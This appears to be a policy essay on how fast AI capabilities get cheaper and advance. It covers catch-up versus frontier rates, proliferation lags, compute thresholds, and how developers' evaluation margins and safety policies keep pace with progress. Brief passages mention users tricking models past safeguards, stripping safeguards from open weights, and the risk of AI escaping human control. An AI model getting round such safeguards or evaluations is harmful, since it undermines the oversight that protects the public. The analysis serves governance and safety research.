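Henry Josephson, one of the researchers, suggests in an article for Epoch AI's newsletter, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. These innovations also give large developers a research advantage, because a technique that looks useless in a small test may prove valuable in a large one.

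Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress had not slowed even though few developers could afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that what leading companies call a small experiment may use hundreds of advanced chips, more than most outside researchers can get. Both points seem right. Together they suggest that a developer needs a lot of compute to find these methods but doesn't need to test each one in a full-sized training run.

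### How much is better data

If software improves tenfold a year, it should have improved a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho doubts that algorithms alone could have done this, because the two models have fairly similar designs. Byrnes, who has no experience training language models, argues that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year.

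Byrnes puts other improvements in separate categories. One is enabling models to handle longer texts. Another is making better use of particular chips, which takes constant work and is limited because no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity. A third is better data, and the last is changes such as reasoning training that add abilities but don't fit neatly into a measure of efficiency.

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later, about 600 times less.

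| Source of the saving | Byrnes's rough estimate |
|---|---|
| Better data | 8× |
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5× |

Byrnes chose these numbers, rather than measuring them, to show that the account was plausible. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold, or a little under twofold a year. That rate is much slower than MIRI's estimates for recent models, but the capability is old and nanochat may not be the cheapest way to match it.

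Beren Millidge makes the strongest case for data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), noting that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 but performs vastly better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge quantities of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Leading companies also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write examples, and two of the firms that organise this work each had revenue of about $1 billion.

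Millidge offered this as an informed opinion and proposed testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same amount of compute. Patel and Han ran a very similar test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a representative public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They then compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

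Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold over the six years, or 1.51-fold a year. Better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold, or 1.24-fold a year. Using both together reduced it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, well below the 44-fold reduction that would result if the two gains multiplied.

This supports Millidge for small models, but the balance could change at larger scales. A small model has little capacity, so the choice of training data matters a great deal. A large model can absorb much more text of mixed quality, and strict filtering may leave too little for it to learn from. Forethought cites research which found that filtering helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han add that better model designs may have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit their experiment could not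 measure.

The importance of data is also consistent with the findings about transformers and LSTMs. A co-author of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* replied to readers of Millidge's essay that the paper's figures concern prediction error and do not show how much data contributed to capabilities. Better data could greatly improve a model's exam scores without making it much better at predicting ordinary web text.

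Data affects the two rates differently depending on who has it. Public datasets and the outputs of stronger models help followers catch up. When a leading company buys examples from experts and keeps them private, they help extend the frontier, at least until other companies train on the resulting model's answers.

### When each rate is faster

Catch-up should be faster while followers can learn from much stronger models and while others can copy most of the leaders' improvements. Leaders can take away most of the saving from distillation by offering their best models only to selected customers, or not at all. Even with access to those models, followers would need their own reinforcement learning to match the leaders' reasoning, because imitation alone does not seem to be enough.

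Frontier efficiency can improve faster than the cost of existing capabilities falls when new methods give larger gains at larger scale and leading developers are rapidly adding compute. Forethought gives an estimated efficiency gain of 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with the historical increase in compute. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same inventions would have produced only a 155-fold gain, most of it from the transformer.

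Whether efficiency gains depend on scale affects both policies that cap compute and policies that hold back algorithms. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict research into algorithms, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If much of that fall depended on growing compute, the cap would stay effective for longer than the threefold rate implies. Holding back algorithms while compute keeps growing would be harder, because the benefits of a scale-dependent method become more obvious in larger experiments. For example, Forethought argues that even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale.

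Distillation, copying and savings from better data can continue when frontier compute is flat, but scale-dependent gains cannot. Models improved over the recent year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data and training methods contributed more than scale. A developer that measured its software gains in such a period could underestimate a next model trained with ten times more compute, because its existing methods might work better at that scale.

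## Which rate sets the time before a capability spreads

The catch-up rate determines how long an actor must wait before it can afford to train a model that matches an existing one. Suppose the first developer spends $C_0$ on training and a smaller actor can spend only $B$. If the cost of a match falls by a factor of $r$ each year, it is $C_0/r^t$ after $t$ years. The smaller actor can afford it once that equals $B$, so the wait in years is

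$$t = \frac{\ln(C_0/B)}{\ln r}$$

If the training compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, an actor with a thousandth of the first developer's budget must wait 6.3 years to reproduce it. The wait is 2.5 years at MIRI's median rate of 16-fold a year and 1.7 years at its headline rate of 60-fold.

Hardware also gets cheaper, and the actor's budget may grow. If the same money buys $h$ times more computing each year and the budget grows by a factor of $g$, the wait becomes

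$$t = \frac{\ln(C_0/B)}{\ln r + \ln h + \ln g}$$

Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, puts $h$ at about 1.3. Budgets vary much more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A criminal group or a small company is unlikely to sustain that growth, so the last column of this table assumes the budget doubles each year.

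| Yearly fall in training compute | Wait from this alone | With cheaper hardware | With cheaper hardware and a doubling budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6.3 years | 5.1 years | 3.4 years |
| 5× | 4.3 years | 3.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 16× | 2.5 years | 2.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 60× | 1.7 years | 1.6 years | 1.4 years |

The fivefold row shows the effect of mistakenly using the frontier software gain. Fivefold is roughly the yearly gain the ECI trend implies for the frontier if training compute also grows fivefold a year. If the true catch-up rate were 16-fold, a government using the fivefold rate would expect the capability to spread in 4.3 years, but it would take only 2.5. With the lowest frontier estimates, around twofold, the government would expect it to take ten years. Even an accurate frontier rate is the wrong one to use here because it leaves out distillation and copying, which help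 small actors most.

The formula is only a rough guide. Small actors also have to pay for experiments, and if those tripled the total cost, the wait would be almost five months longer at a rate of 16-fold a year. If the first developer used ten times more compute than it needed, as xAI may have done with Grok 3, the wait would be ten months shorter. Methods that work best at large scale may also save a small actor less than the average rate suggests.

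### When the price of use matters more

Training cost is the right input for an actor that can't get anyone else's model, such as a government under sanctions or a group that wants an ability nobody will sell or publish. It is also the right input for rules that restrict training.

An actor that can download a model or pay for access needs only enough money to run it. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

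The same formula works for running costs, with the cost of the whole harmful project in place of $C_0$ and the rate of price decline in place of $r$. If a project would need $1 million of model use and the attacker has $10,000, the attacker would have to wait 1.8 years if prices fall 13-fold a year, which is Roodman's average, and 2.9 years if they fall fivefold a year.

### How far behind the followers are

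Measured lags are much shorter than most of the waits in the table. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best released models by three months on average, or about 7 ECI points. For the first months of 2026, it put the lag at four months, or 8 points, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A gap of four months doesn't quite match a gap of 8 points. The frontier of released models has been rising by about 14 points a year, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Scores for individual models also suggest that four months is somewhat short. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 152. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier.

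Part of the difficulty is that a lag can be measured backwards or forwards. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01, also draws this distinction. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader had what the follower has now, and the forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach what the leader has now. The proliferation buffer for a new capability is a forward-looking lag, so nobody can observe it until it is over.

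Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Since then, scaling01 has argued that the benchmark results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 make the American lead less clear.

The lag for ordinary consumers is only slightly longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

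General scores can also hide longer lags in particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities.

All these figures count only released models. If a developer uses a model privately for several months before releasing it, the capability has existed for that much longer than the figures show.

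Lags also depend on what the leading developers are working on. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek-V3 almost matched GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 against 95.5 on a composite of benchmarks. Before then, OpenAI had mostly been making GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter. A short lag measured at such a time may lengthen when the leader makes its next large advance.

### One developer can end the wait for everyone

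A person with $2,500 to train a model as good as one that cost $100 million, the reported upper figure for GPT-4, would have 1/40,000 of the original budget. They would have to wait 3.8 years at a catch-up rate of 16-fold a year, or 9.6 years at threefold a year. However, $2,500 also buys the graphics card that can run near-frontier models within a year.

The owner of the card doesn't have to train anything. A well-funded developer catches up with the leader and then gives the weights away. For the public, the wait ends when the first developer that is willing to publish its weights does so:

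$$t_{\text{public}} = \min_j\left(\frac{\ln(C_0/B_j)}{\ln r} + d_j\right)$$

Here $j$ runs over the developers willing to publish, $B_j$ is developer $j$'s budget, and $d_j$ is the time it needs to learn the methods, train the model and release it. Ignoring $d_j$, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget needs ten months at a rate of 16-fold a year. Once it releases the model, everyone else gets it the same day, whatever their budgets.

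Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, an eleventh of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. It came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. Even if the compute needed to match a capability fell 60-fold a year, an 11-fold reduction should take seven months.

Such a quick match has several possible explanations. The estimate for GPT-5 may be too high, and Moonshot had begun its own research long before GPT-5 appeared. Distillation may also have helped. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, and about 4 billion have been enough to distil DeepSeek-R1.

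How long the public waits therefore depends heavily on a few companies' decisions, which have changed often. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, but Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights. Alibaba also appears to be keeping more models closed. Baidu, by contrast, opened its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek's example.

If the best-funded developer still willing to publish had a hundredth of the leader's budget instead of a tenth, the wait at a 16-fold catch-up rate would double from 10 months to 20. One company's decision to stop publishing could therefore change the wait as much as a large error in the catch-up rate.

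### Release, paid access and theft

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the cost of training no longer affects who can have the model. Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If only a small group had received the weights, the authorities might be able to stop them from spreading, but would struggle to prove that no other copies existed.

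Paid access can bring the buffer close to zero, because customers can use the model from the day it goes on sale. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that safeguards against dangerous requests may fail because users find ways to trick models into answering. With open weights, small teams can remove many safeguards cheaply.

A model can be stolen before it goes on sale. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's first Llama model leaked online a week after Meta began offering it to researchers on request. Training normally creates many copies of a model on different chips, and developers save more copies along the way. Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem, partly because the developer's own staff could take a copy more easily than outsiders could. A company that deleted a dangerous model after training it could not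 prove to other countries that no copies remained.

Falling costs indirectly affect all three routes by increasing the number of developers who might release, sell or lose a model. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3. Having more developers makes it more likely that at least one will publish its weights or protect them badly.

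### Using the time or trying to extend it

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner bases a policy argument on the falling cost of existing capabilities. She agrees that advanced AI could help terrorists attack infrastructure or make biological weapons, and that society isn't ready. But she rejects the conclusion that governments should try to indefinitely prevent such models from spreading.

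The argument depends on what a policy targets. A government that wants to follow progress towards the most powerful systems has what Toner calls a frontier target, and it can watch the few companies with the largest computing clusters. The ability to help a novice make smallpox is a fixed-capability target, and the number of people who can reach it grows every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin with enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

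Toner would instead treat the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society knows what is coming and can prepare. For biological threats, preparation could include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many strains.

This buffer can begin before the capability exists, as soon as people can clearly forecast it. Companies can therefore lengthen it by delaying the release of open models by months or years, which Toner supports, and researchers can lengthen it by giving earlier warning. For example, companies run trials to measure how much their models help people with tasks relevant to biological weapons. Toner thought that the buffer for models able to help novices create known pathogens had already begun.

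Bernardi and colleagues group such preparations by the point at which they interrupt the harm. No matter who has the model, a company can prepare for fraudulent emails written with AI by making staff contact details harder to find, training staff to spot the emails, or putting misleading documents on its servers so that stolen files are worth less.

Toner's main opponents are Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep catastrophic capabilities away from terrorists permanently. By Toner's account, they would do this by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. The case for their strategy is strongest where a single successful attack could kill millions and defence is slow or much more expensive than attack, because extra time to prepare is of little use if preparation can't stop the attack.

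Barnett also favours restrictions, but mainly on training. Barnett wants governments to be able to stop AI development if they ever decide it has become too dangerous. They could monitor large training clusters far more easily than every small cluster that could run a dangerous model after its release. Because nobody knows where the point of no return lies, Barnett recommends tracking chips and building the means of verification now, although these steps wouldn't themselves halt development.

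Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against relying on nonproliferation in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say it can delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most, because open-weight models and paid access already keep publicly available capabilities close behind the frontier. For a longer delay, governments would have to license models and restrict open weights, and perhaps paid access too. These measures would burden companies and ordinary users, not only the people who cause harm.

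They also consider nonproliferation brittle. If it were society's main defence, one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it. Resilience spreads defences across many institutions, and those defences remain useful whoever has the technology. For example, software that finds security flaws faster than any human has been freely available for years, and defenders now use it as a standard tool.

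Kapoor and Narayanan accept that such transitions can be painful and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They also admit that governments have invested little in resilience. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government has found difficult. Restricting a few companies looks easier because the executive branch can act alone.

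Their "few months" figure applies to current conditions, in which several strong developers publish their weights. If all of those developers stopped publishing them, and security and paid access were tight, an actor with a thousandth of the leader's budget would wait 1.7 to 6.3 years, according to the table, without accounting for cheaper hardware. That would be a substantial gain, but it would require Chinese developers to take part, and it would do little to delay a rival government that could afford its own large training runs.

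The value of the extra time depends on the defence. A few months may be enough to repair a widely used program, but not to replace old equipment in thousands of hospitals or build vaccine factories. For misuse, the most practical approach seems to be Toner's, which is to delay release where a short delay would help and to start the slow preparations before the capability arrives. Toner admits that this could still fail if AI advances very quickly, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation more dangerous. Toner also excludes the risk of AI systems escaping human control, to which society has no comparable experience of adapting.

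### Whether compute caps would slow the catch-up rate

Governments could try to lengthen the buffer by limiting the compute available for research. Barnett (2025) tested this idea on 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the original publication to estimate the total operations used in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

Either a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 or a limit of eight Nvidia H100 chips would still have allowed about half of the 36 innovations. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight older chips, well within both limits. Nine of the innovations were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so they needed almost no computation to test, although some needed many chips at once.

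Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls on chips were unlikely to slow it in rival states. Researchers under a cap would probably also find ways to use less compute, so more than half of the innovations might still have been made. They might even focus on methods that work well with little compute, which small actors need most.

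The study probably understates the compute required, too, because it leaves out failed experiments and later work to confirm that a method still helps at large scale. It also leaves out the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and all later stages of training, including reinforcement learning. The study counts every innovation equally, so losing half of them could mean losing much more or much less than half of the progress.

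Among innovations that needed significant computation, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and a cap at that level might then slow progress. The evidence supports doubt that caps would slow the kind of research done so far, but it is weaker for the reasoning methods behind most recent gains.

### How a fixed threshold loses reach

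Some proposed rules apply only to training runs above a fixed number of operations. As the catch-up rate compounds, such a rule stops covering models that it once would have caught. If the threshold is $T$ and a capability first takes $F_0$ operations, it drops below the threshold after

$$t = \frac{\ln(F_0/T)}{\ln r}$$

years. This is the time-to-spread formula with the threshold in place of the budget. Cheaper hardware makes no difference, because the rule counts operations and not money.

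For a capability that first takes 10²⁶ FLOP, the requirement falls as follows:

| Years later | 3× a year | 16× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²² |
| 3 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²² | 5 × 10²⁰ |

A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would stop covering this capability after 2.1 years at the threefold rate, ten months at the 16-fold rate and less than seven months at the 60-fold rate.

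Released models already show the effect. GPT-4, which scores 126 on the ECI, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover it. The same threshold would miss Kimi K2.5, which scores 22 points higher.

A regulator could lower the threshold every year to keep pace. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 16-fold a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ would have to drop to about 4 × 10²² after two years. That is less compute than it took to train GPT-3 in 2020, so the rule would cover dozens of organisations and many harmless models.

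Lower thresholds are also harder to enforce. Eight H100 chips running for a year at 40% of their maximum speed can perform about 10²³ FLOP. A capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would need only that much after 6.3, 2.5 or 1.7 years at the three rates. If the rules left clusters of that size unmonitored, someone could then train a dangerous model without inspectors knowing. Barnett warns that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train one.

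Two other developments could weaken training-compute thresholds sooner. Developers are learning to spread one training run across many clusters, each of which may be too small to attract monitoring. A model trained below the threshold may also become dangerous if its users let it reason for longer, which adds nothing to its training compute.

A threshold that moves with the frontier avoids part of the problem. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that rules based on relative performance may stay workable longer than rules based on an absolute level. Such rules would keep the most advanced developers under supervision but let older dangerous capabilities spread.

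Barnett's alternative is to slow the catch-up rate directly by restricting research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Barnett doubts that governments could hold back AI progress for more than a few months without such restrictions. Inspectors might interview researchers regularly, and only a fairly small number of people can currently advance the frontier. But researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections, and governments may not open their classified programmes to rivals. Restrictions on people would also be much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

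## Which rate sets the margin against a jump in the best models

A developer that has just found its best model safe needs to know how much better its models could become before the next assessment. The margin against a jump in the best models has to cover growth in training compute, software efficiency gains at the frontier, and any improvement from further training, tools or prompting after a model is tested.

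### From one assessment to the next

These effects multiply. Suppose a developer's training compute grows by a factor of $g$ a year, better methods and data are worth a further factor of $G$, and improvements to finished models are worth a factor of $p$. Effective compute then grows by $gGp$ a year. If the developer must reassess its models whenever effective compute has grown by a factor of $M$, the next assessment is due after

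$$t = 12\,\frac{\ln M}{\ln(gGp)}\ \text{months}$$

The table uses a trigger of fourfold growth. For illustration, it assumes that training compute grows fourfold a year and that finished models don't improve, so $p$ is 1. The point values are calculated by assuming that a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points on the ECI.

| Yearly software gain | Yearly growth in effective compute | Months until the fourfold trigger | Growth in six months | ECI points in six months |
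|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 12× | 6.7 | 3.5× | 5 |
| 10× | 40× | 4.5 | 6.3× | 8 |
| 16× (MIRI's median catch-up rate) | 64× | 4.0 | 8× | 9 |
| 60× (MIRI's headline catch-up rate) | 240× | 3.0 | 15× | 12 |

If the true software gain is tenfold, a developer that uses the 60-fold catch-up rate will test every three months when every four and a half months would be enough. A developer that assumes threefold makes a more dangerous mistake, because it will wait 6.7 months, and by then its effective compute will have grown almost eightfold instead of fourfold.

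A fourfold increase corresponds to about 6 ECI points, however long it takes, though the conversion is uncertain and the figure could be anywhere from 4 to 8. If a dangerous capability begins at 170, a developer with a fourfold margin has to treat any model above 164 as already dangerous. In the tenfold case, the frontier rises 8 points in six months, so a model that scored 163 at one assessment could pass 170 before the next.

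The margin must also cover growth during testing. At a growth rate of 40-fold a year, effective compute increases by 36% in a month, so a month of testing raises the necessary margin from 4-fold to 5.4-fold.

Compute also grows in steps. A developer might go a year without a larger training run and then use ten times more compute in a single one. The developer knows how large its next run will be, and that size is a better guide to its margin than the industry's average growth. It can also test the model partway through training.

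### Improvements to a finished model

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed ways of improving a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser, prompting it to reason step by step, and having it pick the best of several answers. They estimated that the typical improvement was equivalent to using 5 to 30 times as much training compute. Any further training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original run.

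Those gains would be worth about 7 to 15 ECI points, so a single technique could use up a fourfold margin. But the figures come from particular tasks and older models. Developers now train models to reason and use tools before release, so prompting a current model to think step by step can't bring the same gain again.

New techniques have appeared since, including reasoning training, which gave a one-off gain of roughly tenfold. When OpenAI revised its safety policy in 2025, it said that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It had therefore built automated tests that could keep up with these improvements, and used them alongside slower expert studies.

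These improvements need a separate allowance only if the software figure leaves them out. Estimates based on the scores of released models already include later training, so a further allowance would count it twice. The older threefold estimate covers only pre-training. Adding a threefold allowance to it brings the total to 36-fold a year, and the fourfold trigger is then reached after 4.6 months instead of 6.7.

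A yearly allowance also works badly for sudden gains. An allowance of threefold a year is only 1.7-fold over six months, which would not cover the gain from another technique as effective as reasoning training.

Open-weight models need a wider margin because their developers can't withdraw them if a later assessment goes badly. Users can keep improving such a model for as long as it circulates. If improvements are equivalent to tripling compute each year, two years of them would be equivalent to nine times as much compute, or almost 10 points.

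### The margins developers have set

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last fully assessed model. A model met this threshold if it had either a fourfold increase in effective compute, judged by automated tests in risky subjects, or six months' worth of later training and similar improvements. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no good way to measure them.

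A footnote estimates the pace of AI progress from 2018 to 2024 at about 35-fold a year. This figure multiplies 4.2-fold yearly growth in training compute by 2.8-fold from better algorithms and an informally estimated threefold from post-training. Anthropic used it to define a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, not to choose the fourfold trigger, but it also shows how the two parts of the trigger would have worked together. Compute and algorithms alone would take 6.7 months to reach fourfold, so the six-month limit would come first. By then, the total increase, including post-training, would be 5.9-fold, or about 8 points.

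The 2.8-fold figure comes from the 2024 study of language models by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, so it is an old catch-up rate for pre-training. Multiplying it by the post-training allowance gives 8.4-fold. That total was reasonable, since it is close to Ho's later guess of tenfold for all software progress.

The fourfold trigger would still have worked if the 35-fold estimate had been wrong, because the policy defined effective compute by performance. A fourfold increase meant whatever improvement would have come from training the baseline model with four times the compute. Unlike a calendar limit, the trigger would therefore have taken effect sooner if software improved faster than expected, as long as the tests could detect the improvement.

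Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had also required a sixfold buffer. Because it required tests at every fourfold increase, the buffer left a spare factor of 1.5, or about six weeks of progress at 35-fold a year. Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise number. At the same time, it extended the limit for post-training improvements from three months to six because it had found that the shorter interval pushed its teams to test more often but less thoroughly.

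Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, set a goal of testing models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It relied on "early warning evaluations", easier tests that a model should pass at least one such interval before it reaches a dangerous level. Because this minimum margin was the same size as the interval between tests, it left no time for the testing itself unless the early tests were easier than required.

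The 2026 versions of both policies contain no compute multiple. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish such an analysis within 30 days.

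Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) requires an assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have improved enough to undermine the case that the risk is acceptable. "Alert thresholds" are meant to show when a model may reach a critical level before its next assessment. Google DeepMind may test more often or move these thresholds if progress makes the safety buffer inadequate, as version 2.0 of the framework already allowed.

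The new rules can adapt to a change in pace, but they make the margin hard for outsiders to check, because two people could reasonably disagree about whether a model is "significantly" more capable. A fourfold increase is a more definite claim, but Anthropic admitted in its older policy that measuring effective compute was an open research question, so that number was less exact than it looked.

Anthropic's return to scheduled reports makes the rate of progress more important. At 40-fold a year, progress could amount to 4 to 8 points in the three to six months between reports. If points accumulated twice as fast, it could amount to 8 to 16.

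The consequences of reaching a threshold have also changed. Under the older policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it and strengthen its safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the 2026 rewrite dropped the implied promise to pause if the company could not keep risks acceptably low. They welcomed the new reports, especially for covering internal models, but noted that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress. Even a well-chosen margin gives little protection if a developer can use it up and carry on as before.

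### Cheap recipes at large scale

A method that a small developer invents to save money can cause a jump in the best models when a large developer adopts it. The transformer is the clearest example. Current frontier models still use it, though they take millions of times more compute to train than its inventors' experiments did.

A more recent example is DeepSeek-V3, which matched Llama 3.1-405B with about an eleventh of the chip time. If the whole saving came from methods that work equally well at any scale, Meta could have used them with its original budget and gained the equivalent of 11 times as much compute. That is about 10 ECI points, well beyond a fourfold margin. If the gain grew with scale as fast as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, it would be about 25-fold, or 14 points.

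The real gain would be smaller if part of the saving came from distillation or strict data filtering. OpenAI and Anthropic may already have been using similar methods in secret, in which case they would have gained less than Meta.

A sudden fall in the cost of matching last year's models can be an early warning of a jump in the best models. To check, a leading developer could train small models of several sizes with both its own training recipe and the one behind the fall, without using a stronger model's outputs. If the new recipe's advantage holds or grows as the models get larger, the developer should add that advantage to the margin before starting its next large run.

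In this case, the catch-up rate does matter to the buffer against a frontier jump, but the developer needs to know how far its own methods are behind the best available ones, not the average rate. That gap might be close to zero for a company that already has the best methods and tenfold for one that has fallen behind.

### Capabilities that appear suddenly

Smooth growth in effective compute can abruptly change what a model can do. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and fails if the model gets any of them wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed in about 4% of attempts. At 97% per step it will succeed in 40%, and at 99% in 74%. Its score on a test of single steps would rise modestly, while its score on a test of the whole attack would stay near zero and then jump.

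Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk from misalignment is low, but lists sudden changes with scale among that argument's limitations. A wider margin in effective compute helps only if something detectable happens before the dangerous capability appears. Early warning tests are meant to find such signs. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, treated the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours as a checkpoint on the way to automated AI research.

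These tests become less informative as models improve. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, notes that the model beat the top human performance on every automated research task in the test suite, so the suite could no longer distinguish between stronger models. Anthropic turned to staff opinions, and only one of 18 people surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The survey is useful evidence, but it doesn't measure how far the model is from a threshold.

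Better tests can be too slow to keep up with the best models. Anthropic (2026) admitted, when it rewrote its policy, that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Those tests therefore could not show whether the risk was low or high. Longer laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models became available before the trials ended. If a trial takes six months and the frontier rises 14 points a year, the trial's results describe a model 7 points behind the current best.

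### When AI does more of the research

Every calculation so far assumes that the rate of progress stays constant between assessments. It may be rising, because developers now use AI for much of their research.

The evaluator METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying this question. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), relies heavily on private evidence, most of which Anthropic removed from the public version. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4 times.

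METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress in less well-defined work may have sped up less.

Dividing the time to the fourfold trigger by METR's estimates shows how much the acceleration could matter:

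| Pace compared with before | Months if software had been improving 3× a year | Months if software had been improving 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| 1.4× | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9× | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 2.8× | 2.4 | 1.6 |

In the tenfold column, METR's central estimate gives a shorter interval than the three months given by the 60-fold catch-up rate. Some estimates of the frontier software gain already include data from 2026, so applying the full acceleration to them would count part of it twice. But the comparison still shows that the catch-up rate isn't a reliable upper limit.

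If compute growth stays the same, software must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace of progress. In an example from Anthropic's 2026 policy, compute and algorithms each improve threefold a year, for a ninefold total gain. Doubling that pace means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If compute still grows only threefold, software has to improve 27-fold. Starting from fourfold compute growth and a tenfold software gain, the same doubling would require a 400-fold software gain.

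A rising pace makes the problem worse, but only slightly within one interval. If the pace grew at a steady rate and doubled over a year, the first six months would bring about 20% more progress than if the pace had stayed constant. An error in the starting pace could easily matter more. Cotra (2026) warns in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. On that path, a margin adequate for one interval would soon be too small, and regular testing would not be enough to keep up.

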